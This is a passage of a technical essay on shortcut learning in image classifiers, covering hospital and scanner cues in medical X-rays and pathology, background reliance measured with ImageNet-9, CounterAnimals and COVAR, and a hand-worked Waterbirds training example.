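Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran such a test on four public collections, including the NIH images. They sampled 100,000 X-rays from each, cropped them tightly to the lungs and covered both top corners with black patches. A ResNet-50 still identified the right collection 99.28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Its accuracy was 98.96 per cent when they blanked out everything except the lungs, the heart and the large vessels around them.

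Their other experiments suggest what the cue consists of. Shrinking the cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels left the score at 93.67 per cent. Cutting them into patches and shuffling the patches left it at 97.81 per cent, so the layout of the chest is not essential. Shuffling every pixel, which preserves only the mix of dark and light values, lowered it to 62.52 per cent. A good part of the cue is therefore pixel brightness, and much of the rest is fine texture. Line drawings of the organs' outlines still gave 88.62 per cent. On average the two lungs filled 33 per cent of the frame in the Spanish collection and 26 per cent in the Stanford one, which may reflect how technicians position patients and frame the picture.

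Training on a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, another of Zech and colleagues' networks distinguished inpatient from emergency-department portable X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent among the inpatient X-rays and 32.8 per cent among the emergency ones. When the researchers inspected the images themselves, they found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. They had not noticed the inversion until then, although it is obvious to anyone who looks at the images.

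### COVID-19: when the source and the label coincide

In 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Positive images were scarce, so several of them took all their positives from one collection and all their negatives from another. Prevalence was therefore 100 per cent in one source and 0 per cent in the other. This makes the gap in log-odds, which was 3.76 in Zech and colleagues' data, infinite, and any trace that identifies the source predicts the label perfectly.

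DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up by combining 408 positive X-rays, which others had gathered from journal figures and websites, with negatives from the NIH collection. Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers trained networks on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, and tested them on the first dataset. Using simpler networks did not help, nor did restricting the Spanish positives to X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

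Attribution maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues checked these regions by altering the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, each image's predicted odds of COVID-19 moved towards the class its new marker came from, and moved more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture raised the odds. These tests are better evidence of what the network used than the maps are.

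Zech and colleagues had recommended testing at outside hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can pass such a test while still relying on a shortcut, if the same shortcut works at the new hospital. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back, at both old and new hospitals. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both of their datasets. Technicians often take the X-ray from the front when a patient is too ill to stand, so a network could use the beam's direction as a sign of serious illness at almost any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That share is hard to measure because the score at an outside hospital reflects both real signs of disease and shortcuts that also work there.

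Cropping and masking can remove markers and shoulders, but they don't change the contrast or sharpness of the lungs. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested for these two cues in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital, divided them at random into two classes and altered the sharpness of one class. Because the X-rays were all normal and randomly divided, a network trained to separate the classes could learn only sharpness. They trained a second set of these "detectives" for contrast in the same way, then ran both sets on COVID-19 collections.

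In COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detective separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither had been trained on COVID-19 labels. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

The researchers also trained two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx had a perfect internal AUC of 1.00 but scored only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. The second was trained on images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals in the same months. It scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. Anyone choosing by internal score would have picked the first classifier, which was little better than chance on the other collections. COVIDx differs from the Henry Ford data in other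 ways too, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison shows that careful data collection can prevent much of the problem.

### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) later used a task with no plausible medical content. They trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American osteoarthritis study to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* gives the number of X-rays as over 25,000. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

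Neither score is high, but both are well above the 0.5 expected if a knee X-ray held no clue to what a patient eats or drinks. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier paper on the same X-rays, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could tell which clinic an X-ray came from with over 95 per cent accuracy, and that patients' characteristics differed considerably from clinic to clinic. If people near one clinic eat more beans than people near another, recognising the clinic helps to predict who eats them. The X-rays probably also contain clues to sex, age and weight, which are correlated with drinking habits, so differences between scanners may not fully explain the scores.

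The researchers tried to remove such cues, with little success. Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a network prevented from using one cue will use another that it had not used before, and that the networks could also learn the year of the X-ray. If the label had been an early sign of arthritis instead of beans, people might have mistaken an AUC of 0.73 for a discovery.

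### Whether medical models still do this

Recent chest X-ray models still lose much of their accuracy on another hospital's images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections and tested each one on all four. A DenseNet trained on the Spanish collection had an AUC, averaged over six labels, of 0.944 on that collection, 0.814 on the NIH images, 0.646 on Stanford's and 0.578 on those from Boston. The scores depended more on the pair of collections used for training and testing than on the choice of network. A ResNet-101 trained on NIH images scored almost as well on the Spanish images (0.895) as on NIH images (0.913), but only 0.506 on the Boston images.

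Rafferty and Rajan also fixed the cut-off for a positive answer at the home hospital and used the same one elsewhere, as a clinic would probably do. In Boston, a ResNet-50 trained on NIH images then flagged nearly everyone, catching 99.9 per cent of the positives but correctly clearing only 0.1 per cent of the negatives. A hospital term could produce this, since adding a few points to every patient's score pushes healthy patients over the cut-off too. But adding the same amount to every score would not lower the AUC to 0.506, because it leaves the order of the patients unchanged. Poor labels may also have contributed, as two radiologists who checked a sample often disagreed with the public labels. These results are good evidence that models fail to transfer, but weaker evidence about which cues are responsible.

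Some newer models learn from X-rays and written reports together. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested one of them on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. The drain is a sign of treatment, like the intensive care behind the asthma rule, and it is missing in the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. An older network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without, while the newer model scored 0.840 and 0.812.

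There are two reasons to doubt this apparent progress. First, a program had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that the program had marked as having none. Second, if the model simply adds points for a drain, the points cancel out when all the patients in a group have drains, just as a hospital term cancels out within a hospital. The team also looked for a scanner cue in the Spanish images, but one manufacturer's machines had supplied only four positive test cases, and the team considers the result inconclusive.

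An obvious remedy is to train the network to rely on the lungs. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty whenever an attribution map gave more weight to the area outside the lungs than to the lungs. A second penalty discouraged the network from relying much more on brightness, texture or shape than on the other two. On a COVID-19 collection, a DenseNet's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But the training and test images both came from this collection, which combines images from several hospitals and datasets. A network that recognised an image's source from the texture of the lungs could satisfy the first penalty completely. *Mask of Truth* describes a similar limitation in photographs of the eye, where an explanation can highlight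 the correct region while the network uses the wrong feature in it.

Image classifiers can also rely on hospital cues in pathology. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue, and laboratories differ in their stains and scanners. Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained once on many images and reused for many tasks, so one shortcut can affect many later systems. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models and found that the medical centre was easier to predict from their internal activations than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse images of different classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports 93 to 99 per cent accuracy in identifying the centre for all but one of the ten. It also describes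 a later comparison of 20 models, in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the activations for differences between centres did not eliminate the problem.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can encode the hospital without relying on it. But the way a model encodes the hospital does seem to matter for its diagnoses. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) measured whether images of the same tissue from different sources lie closer together in a model's activations than images of different tissue from the same source. Across 20 models, those that did better on this measure lost less accuracy to shortcuts in later tasks.

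*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports the other finding, which comes from an experiment with a pathology model called UNI. A researcher trained an extra step that transforms the model's activations to hide which hospital an image came from while keeping the disease predictable. The AUC for naming the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the hospital information was unnecessary for the diagnosis. But the method requires a record of each image's hospital, so it would not have helped with the inverted colours at Mount Sinai before anyone noticed that the two departments differed.

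## ImageNet-9: measuring how much the background decides

A camera trap stays in one place, so the background of its pictures identifies the site, much as the texture of an X-ray identifies the hospital. Each of the 20 sites that Beery and colleagues studied also had its own mix of species, so the background was a clue to the animal. This may be partly why their classifier's error rate roughly doubled at new sites.

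Training on more pictures from the same sites improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. When Beery and colleagues used a quarter, half and then all of the pictures from each site, cropped to the animal, accuracy was 80.6, 83.0 and 83.4 per cent. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference. Finding the animals transferred to new sites better than naming them did. A detector, which draws boxes around the animals in a picture, scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones. Researchers still use these photographs to test models on unfamiliar sites, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

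Cropping images to the animal cut the performance gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11. The background might therefore account for about half of the gap, but sites also differ in lighting and cameras, so its share is hard to determine. A cleaner test would keep the animal and change only the background.

### Nine classes and seven altered versions

Xiao and colleagues built such a test from ImageNet. They grouped 370 of its 1,000 labels into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They grouped the labels because they needed pictures in which someone had drawn a rectangle around the object, and most single labels had too few of these. For each class, ImageNet-9 has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. With nine classes of equal size, guessing gives an accuracy of 11 per cent. A training set about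 four times as large, IN-9L, also includes pictures without rectangles.

Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that estimates which pixels inside the rectangle belong to the object. They then went through the test set by hand and removed bad cut-outs. They made seven altered versions of the original pictures. The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L.

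| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle filled with copies of a strip of background | unchanged | 43.6% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a picture of the same class | 89.9% |
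| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from the next class in the list | 71.2% |

When the object was removed and the gap filled with copied background, the network still classified more than 40% of the images correctly. Accuracy was higher with black silhouettes (No-FG) than with black rectangles, probably because a silhouette keeps the object's outline, so No-FG doesn't test the background alone.

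### The background gap

The *background gap* is a model's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3 per cent on Mixed-Same and 76.3 per cent on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points, or 243 more correct answers out of 4,050 test pictures.

Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same should isolate the effect of the background better than comparing Mixed-Rand with the original pictures. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a fringe of the old background. Both sets of edited pictures have these flaws, so subtracting one score from the other should remove most of their effect.

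The two ResNet-50s look about equally dependent on the background when random backgrounds are compared with the original images, but not when they are compared with same-class backgrounds. The ImageNet-trained network scored 96.2 per cent on the originals and 19.9 points less on random backgrounds. The network trained on IN-9L dropped 20.7 points. The ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points when the new background came from the right class and another 6.0 when the class was random. The IN-9L network lost 6.4 points with the same-class background and another 14.3 with the random one.

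The same-class swap is an imperfect control because "bird" covers 52 ImageNet labels, so a gull may end up in a forest. That removes some scenery the network could have used, so the gap may understate how much the original background helped.

Across several network designs, the gaps were 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for this difference, but it remains unexplained. Training with 144 narrow labels instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, although networks trained to distinguish many similar animals might be expected to rely more on the animals themselves. Adding more training pictures of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

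Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, report that newer networks also have gaps, of about 4.6 to 6 points for large residual networks and vision transformers. They also built a two-stage model in which one network processes the whole picture and selects the patches that seem to belong to the object, and a second network receives only those patches. Its gap was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. Some gap can remain because the first network still receives the background, which may influence the patches it selects.

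### Backgrounds alone and worst-case backgrounds

To measure how much information the backgrounds contain, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on each of the three versions without objects and tested them on ordinary pictures. Accuracy was between 42 and 49 per cent, about four times the chance rate. A little of this came from the objects, because the size of a rectangle reveals the size of the object it covers. A network trained only on objects against black scored 23 per cent on pictures with the object removed, although it had never seen a background.

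Another experiment searched for backgrounds that would make the network answer with the background's class instead of the object's. At least one such background existed for 87.5 per cent of the objects. A single background from an insect picture had this effect on 52 per cent of the objects that were not insects.

The 87.5 per cent figure is the share of objects for which a search found at least one background that fooled the classifier, not its usual error rate. On random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L was still right three times out of four. A search can succeed for most objects even when harmful backgrounds are rare. If each background had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing the answer, trying 207 would be enough to fool the classifier on 87.5 per cent of objects, and ImageNet-9 has 450 test pictures per class to take backgrounds from. The figure matters most if someone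 can choose the background to fool the classifier.

Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on the smaller set needs the background to classify about 35 per cent of pictures, meaning that it labelled the original correctly but failed when the object stood on a random background. They did not check whether it also failed on these pictures when the new background came from the same class. The network's accuracy was 86.0 per cent on the originals, 73.8 per cent on Mixed-Same and 53.6 per cent on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the drop occurred even with a background of the right class. Some of the 35 per cent are therefore probably pictures that the cutting and pasting spoiled. In another 3 per cent of pictures, the original background misled the network, which labelled the object correctly only after the swap.

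Training on random backgrounds removed nearly all of the reliance on background. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.3 per cent on Mixed-Same and 71.5 per cent on Mixed-Rand. It scored only 73.2 per cent on original pictures, 13 points below a network trained on the originals. Most of this loss seems to come from training on rough cut-outs, because a network trained on Mixed-Same, where the background was still a useful cue, reached only 75.0 per cent on original pictures. With cleaner cut-outs, training a network to ignore the background might reduce its accuracy much less.

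### Whether better classifiers use the background less

Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less. In the main text, they write that more accurate models exploit background correlations more but are also more robust when the background changes.

The two statements rest on different tests. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to do better on pictures that contained only a background, so they were better at extracting information from it. They also tended to have smaller background gaps, meaning that a misleading background lowered their accuracy less. The abstract is right if reliance means the change in accuracy when a cue is altered. According to the main text, a network can get better at extracting information from the background while relying on it less, because it has also become better at recognising the object.

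Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks. They covered the object in 31,801 ImageNet pictures with a white patch and had the networks choose from all 1,000 labels, so chance accuracy was 0.1 per cent. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.3 per cent on the unaltered pictures to 0.89 per cent on the covered ones. The accuracy of a much larger network, a ResNeXt-101, fell from 87.4 to 5.88 per cent. When they kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, every network lost accuracy, but the better ones lost less.

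Part of the rise from 0.89 to 5.88 per cent may come from leftover objects rather than scenery. Sehwag and colleagues point out that ImageNet's rectangles sometimes miss an object, such as one of several ants, which then stays in the "background". They compare networks on the assumption that these mistakes affect all of them, but a stronger network is probably also better at recognising leftover objects.

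### When the mask itself is the cue

Covering an object creates an edge that no training picture contains, and the network may respond to that edge. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) labelled each region of a photograph without covering anything, by applying a ResNet-50's final weights separately to each region of its last grid. Zech and colleagues had used the same method to locate the hospital cue in X-rays. In a photograph of a garden spider on its web, the network labelled regions on the web "spider web" and regions on the animal "garden spider".

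Karjauv then covered the spider with a plain patch. The labels for several regions on the web changed to "garden spider", as if the network were using the web in place of the missing animal. To check this, Karjauv had an image generator replace the spider with web. The network now correctly labelled the regions "spider web". But when Karjauv placed the same patch on this spider-free picture, some of the labels changed to "garden spider" again. The colour of the patch made no difference.

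In this photograph, then, the patch itself could cause the change. Nobody knows why it pushed the classifier towards the label of the animal it was meant to cover. The web may still have contributed, since Karjauv tried the patch only on pictures with a web. Covering the spider did not change the label for the picture as a whole, and we cannot tell from one photograph how common the effect is. Still, anyone who had stopped after the first patch would have reported a masking artefact as a context cue.

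Karjauv also covered the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures. The networks still gave at least one background region the covered object's label in 25 to 38 per cent of pictures, depending on the network. For "basketball" the figure was 96 to 98 per cent in three of the networks, apparently because of the players and the court. Military uniforms seemed to prompt the label "bearskin", the tall fur hat of a ceremonial guard. Both explanations are plausible, but the spider example is a reason to test them without a patch.

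This problem affects the versions of ImageNet-9 with black shapes more than it affects the background gap. The gap is the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which both contain pasted edges, so the edges distort it only if they lower accuracy more on some backgrounds than on others. For instance, a dark fringe from a forest might stand out more on snow than on another forest.

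### Some objects depend on the background far more than others

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checked for pasting damage by pasting each object back onto its own background. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than eight. Pasting could still have affected the remaining classifiers, since gains on some pictures can offset losses on others.

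Li combined eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, all from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Twenty ImageNet classifiers labelled each image as one of the eight objects. The table gives part of the result, as the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same object on plain grey.

| Object | Clouds | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
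| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Accuracy for dogs barely changed with the background, but accuracy for aeroplanes fell by half when a building was behind them. An average over all objects, such as the background gap, hides this difference. Aeroplanes did no better against the sky than against grey, and no background in the full table clearly improved on grey, so in this test even a fitting background gave little help.

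Li then used these 20 classifiers to find the pairing of objects and backgrounds with the lowest average accuracy, giving each object a different background. This hardest pairing included aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li tested it with new photographs on another 20 classifiers that had played no part in the choice. The 14 that passed the pasting check scored 50.3 per cent on random pairings and 43.7 per cent on the hardest one, so different classifiers share at least some of the same weaknesses. Aeroplanes and trucks accounted for most of the drop. Without those two objects and their backgrounds, the drop was too uncertain to meet Li's standard of evidence.

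### Farm pictures and the wrong chance level

Researchers can test for reliance on the background without cutting out the object, by showing a trained network only a corner of the picture. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, used this test on eight collections of plant photographs, most of them made for spotting weeds or crop diseases. They trained four networks on whole pictures. Then they cut five 20-by-20-pixel patches from each test picture, one from each corner and one from the centre, and enlarged them to the networks' input size.

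Accuracy on the patches was above chance in six of the eight collections. In WeedCrop, which has two classes, crop and weed, accuracy was 91.1 per cent on the patches and 92.2 per cent on whole pictures. In DeepWeeds, which has nine classes, it was 51.7 per cent on the patches and 68.1 per cent on whole pictures, and chance was 11.1 per cent.

That chance rate is for a guesser who picks each class equally often. If half the pictures belong to one class, a network that always names that class is right half the time without using any cue. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal numbers of pictures from each class. For DeepWeeds, accuracy fell to about the chance level. For WeedCrop, two of the four networks fell to almost exactly 50 per cent, while the other two stayed above it. ImageNet-9 avoids this problem because its classes are all the same size.

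The result held up best in OpenSprayer, a collection for deciding where to spray weeds. Accuracy on its patches was 70.2 per cent before balancing, against a chance rate of 50, and fell only modestly afterwards. But the cue may not be the background, because a patch can contain part of a weed, and the networks had never been given 20 pixels enlarged to fill a whole picture. The test shows that small pieces of these photographs can predict the label, but it would have to be run with the plants masked out to show that the soil around them is enough.

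### CLIP and the trouble with accuracy drops

CLIP is a type of network that learns from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each possible label and choosing the closest match. The CounterAnimals benchmark tests such models on photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. The models are less accurate when the surroundings are uncommon, and the CounterAnimals paper attributes the difference to the background.

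Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute this. They grouped similar patches of each picture, blocked one group at a time inside the network, and measured how much this weakened the picture's match with the chosen label. They counted a mistake as a background error if the groups that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. One CLIP model was wrong on 32.1 per cent of the pictures with common surroundings and 46.6 per cent of those with uncommon ones. Background errors made up 6.2 per cent of the mistakes in the first set and 7.3 per cent in the second. By this count, the background accounts for little more than one point of the 14.5-point rise in the error rate. The most common mistake was to confuse similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and the two sets also differed in the animals' poses.

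The method may undercount mistakes caused by the background. Suppose an animal's coat fits "jaguar" and "cheetah" about equally well, and the grass makes the model choose "cheetah". The coat would still contribute most to the match with "cheetah", so the method would count the mistake as a confusion between animals. But a different test points the same way as this method. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked out the backgrounds in CounterAnimals, the gaps of some CLIP models hardly changed (they stayed at about 10 points for one and 6 for another), so the backgrounds alone cannot explain those gaps.

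Agarwal and colleagues then made their own benchmark, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet labels and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some labels to more than 50 points for others. Background errors rose to 15.6 per cent of all mistakes, but the most common mistake was still confusing similar classes. The editing model may also have altered the objects, and there is no same-class control to show how much that affected the results.

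When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects, the share of background errors roughly doubled in most of the 18 CLIP models they tested and reached 50.7 per cent in one. Larger models were more accurate, but their share of background errors was not consistently smaller. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is less easily misled by spurious cues than ordinary classifiers with a final linear layer. However, CLIP does worse than those classifiers when the picture contains writing or when a name is ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine.

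### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested four of them, including GPT-5, on objects that do and do not fit their surroundings. They kept the pictures the same and changed the questions. For a photograph of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", and for a field with a cow in it, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?". The correct answer stayed the same. The models' F1 scores were between 96 and 100 on 50 questions about expected things, but about 60 on the 50 altered questions, where random guessing would score about 50.

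The researchers also built a larger set of 2,000 such questions, on which GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the best model 79.6. It is hard to tell from these scores how much the models rely on the background. The unexpected objects were chosen from the smaller ones in each picture, so the models may have missed some because of their size. Models may also confuse objects that look alike, such as a cow and a sheep, whatever the background. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

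Other studies that altered the images had mixed results. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the model LLaVA named 62 per cent of objects correctly in the full scene and 71 per cent with the background removed, while InternVL seemed to do better with the background. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that removing the background generally helped when the object was visible, probably by removing distractions. When the object was hidden, the models could find clues to it in the scene. Blurring the background worked best overall. The background can also affect answers about an object's properties. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes models that report the colour of the surroundings instead of the object's.

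### Whether using context is a mistake

Sehwag and colleagues think a good network should give the same correct answer whatever is behind the object, which would make the whole background gap a fault. They propose changing the training loss to penalise any link between the background and the label.

But people use context too. Sehwag and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment in which Irving Biederman and two colleagues flashed drawings of scenes for a fraction of a second and asked whether a particular object had been there. People were less accurate when the object broke the normal relations of the scene, such as by appearing in an unlikely place. The correct labels for camera-trap pictures also depend on context. Beery and colleagues explain that when a frame is too dark or blurred to identify, biologists look at the frames before and after it.

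Xiao and colleagues accept that people also use backgrounds, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. They argue that networks seem to rely on backgrounds more than people do, because a person could recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures without the background. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test people on the swapped pictures, so they have no human background gap to compare with the networks' 6 to 22 points.

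The same use of context can be right in one place and wrong in another. Suppose a dark shape on a beach looks four times as much like a cow as like a seal, but the training pictures of beaches contain 50 seals for every cow. The odds of a cow are then 4 to 50, a probability of about 7 per cent, so "seal" is the best answer. On a beach where cows are as common as seals, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, so "seal" is usually wrong. The classifier combines shape and background correctly in both cases, but the frequencies it learned in training don't hold on the second beach.

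Using context can be harmful even at a site in the classifier's training data because, as Beery and colleagues point out, rare and novel events are often the ones that matter most. If bobcats have never visited a site, its scenery counts as evidence against a bobcat when the first one appears.

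## Waterbirds: why training settles on the easier cue

ImageNet-9 measures how much a finished classifier relies on the background, but not how that reliance develops during training. To study this, researchers often use Waterbirds, a smaller collection in which the background matches the label at a known rate. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and "landbird" for all other birds. In the training set, 95 per cent of each kind of bird are on the matching background, so the four groups formed by combining bird and background have very different sizes.

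| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives these sizes but assigns them to the wrong groups. The table matches sizes to groups as Sagawa and colleagues do, who report 56 waterbirds on land.

In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies worst, and an average that weights each group by its share of the training set. A rule that used only the background would average 95 per cent and have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

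A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent. The average hides such failures because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of it, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by just 1.2 points.

### The first training steps, worked by hand

The bird always determines the label, so a network could reach perfect accuracy without using the background. A model with two weights is enough to show why a network still learns to use the background first.

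Let the label *y* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The bird cue has size 1 and is always right, so its value equals *y*. The background cue has size 3, because it fills more of the picture. Its value is 3*y* in the 95 per cent of pictures where it is right and −3*y* in the rest. In logistic regression, the score *s* is the weighted sum of the two cues. The probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e^−s), and the loss is ln(1 + e^−ys).

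Training starts with both weights at zero, so every picture gets a probability of 0.5 for each label. As a weight increases, the loss on a single picture falls at a rate equal to the probability given to the wrong label, multiplied by the cue's value and by *y*. Averaged over the pictures, this rate is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the bird weight and 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35 for the background weight.

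With a step size of 1, these become the new weights. The model multiplies each weight by its cue to compute a score, so the bird moves the score by 0.5 and the background moves it by 1.35 × 3 = 4.05, which is 8.1 times as much. A cue's size affects the result twice, once through the gradient and once through the score. If both cues had size 1, the background would have 0.9 times the effect of the bird.

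A picture whose background matches the bird now has 4.55 points in favour of the correct label, and the model gives that label a probability of 99 per cent. In a conflicting picture, the background's points are subtracted from the bird's, so the total is −3.55 and the model gives the correct label a probability of only 3 per cent.

Conflicting pictures can correct this because each picture's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability it gives to the wrong label. There are 19 matching pictures for every conflicting one, but each of them now has an error of only about 0.01, against 0.97 for a conflicting picture. The conflicting pictures therefore outweigh the others, and the background weight begins to fall. Both kinds of picture push the bird weight up, but slowly, since most pictures have almost no error left to correct. Continuing the calculation gives these figures:

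| Steps | Points from the bird | Points from the background | Correct label, matching picture | Correct label, conflicting picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.05 | 99% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.89 | 97% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.28 | 97% | 24% |
| 23 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 98% | 51% |

After one training step, the background contributes more than the bird. The bird's contribution becomes larger 22 steps later and keeps growing, while the background's levels off at about 1.5 points.

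If a real network behaves similarly, stopping its training early should hurt the conflicting groups most, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it did. After a short period of training, average accuracy was still 93.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 per cent instead of 60.0. A strong penalty on large weights, which would also keep the weight on the bird from growing, reduced worst-group accuracy to 21.3 per cent.

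### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-weight model, the only way to classify a conflicting picture correctly is to rely on the bird, but a real network can also memorise the picture. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network classified every training picture correctly in all four groups, including the 56 waterbirds on land, yet it misclassified 40 per cent of new pictures in its worst group.

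In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied memorisation in a model almost as simple as the one above. Its inputs were one cue of size 1 that was always right, one cue of size 10 that was right 90 per cent of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise. They trained it on 1,000 examples until it got all of them right. On new examples it was right about 90 per cent of the time when the cues agreed and about 30 per cent of the time when they conflicted.

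The noise makes individual examples easy to memorise. Suppose the model adds a small multiple of one conflicting example's noise to its noise weights, with the sign chosen to favour the correct label. That example's score rises by about 298 times the multiple, because each noise value is multiplied by itself and all the products are positive. For any other example, the products have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving about 17 times the multiple, the square root of 298. The model can therefore correct the exceptions one by one while still using the large, unreliable cue for everything else. Photographs contain plenty of incidental detail that a network could use to memorise them, so some memorising on Waterbirds is likely, although a worst-group accuracy of 60 per cent means that the network had also learned something about birds.

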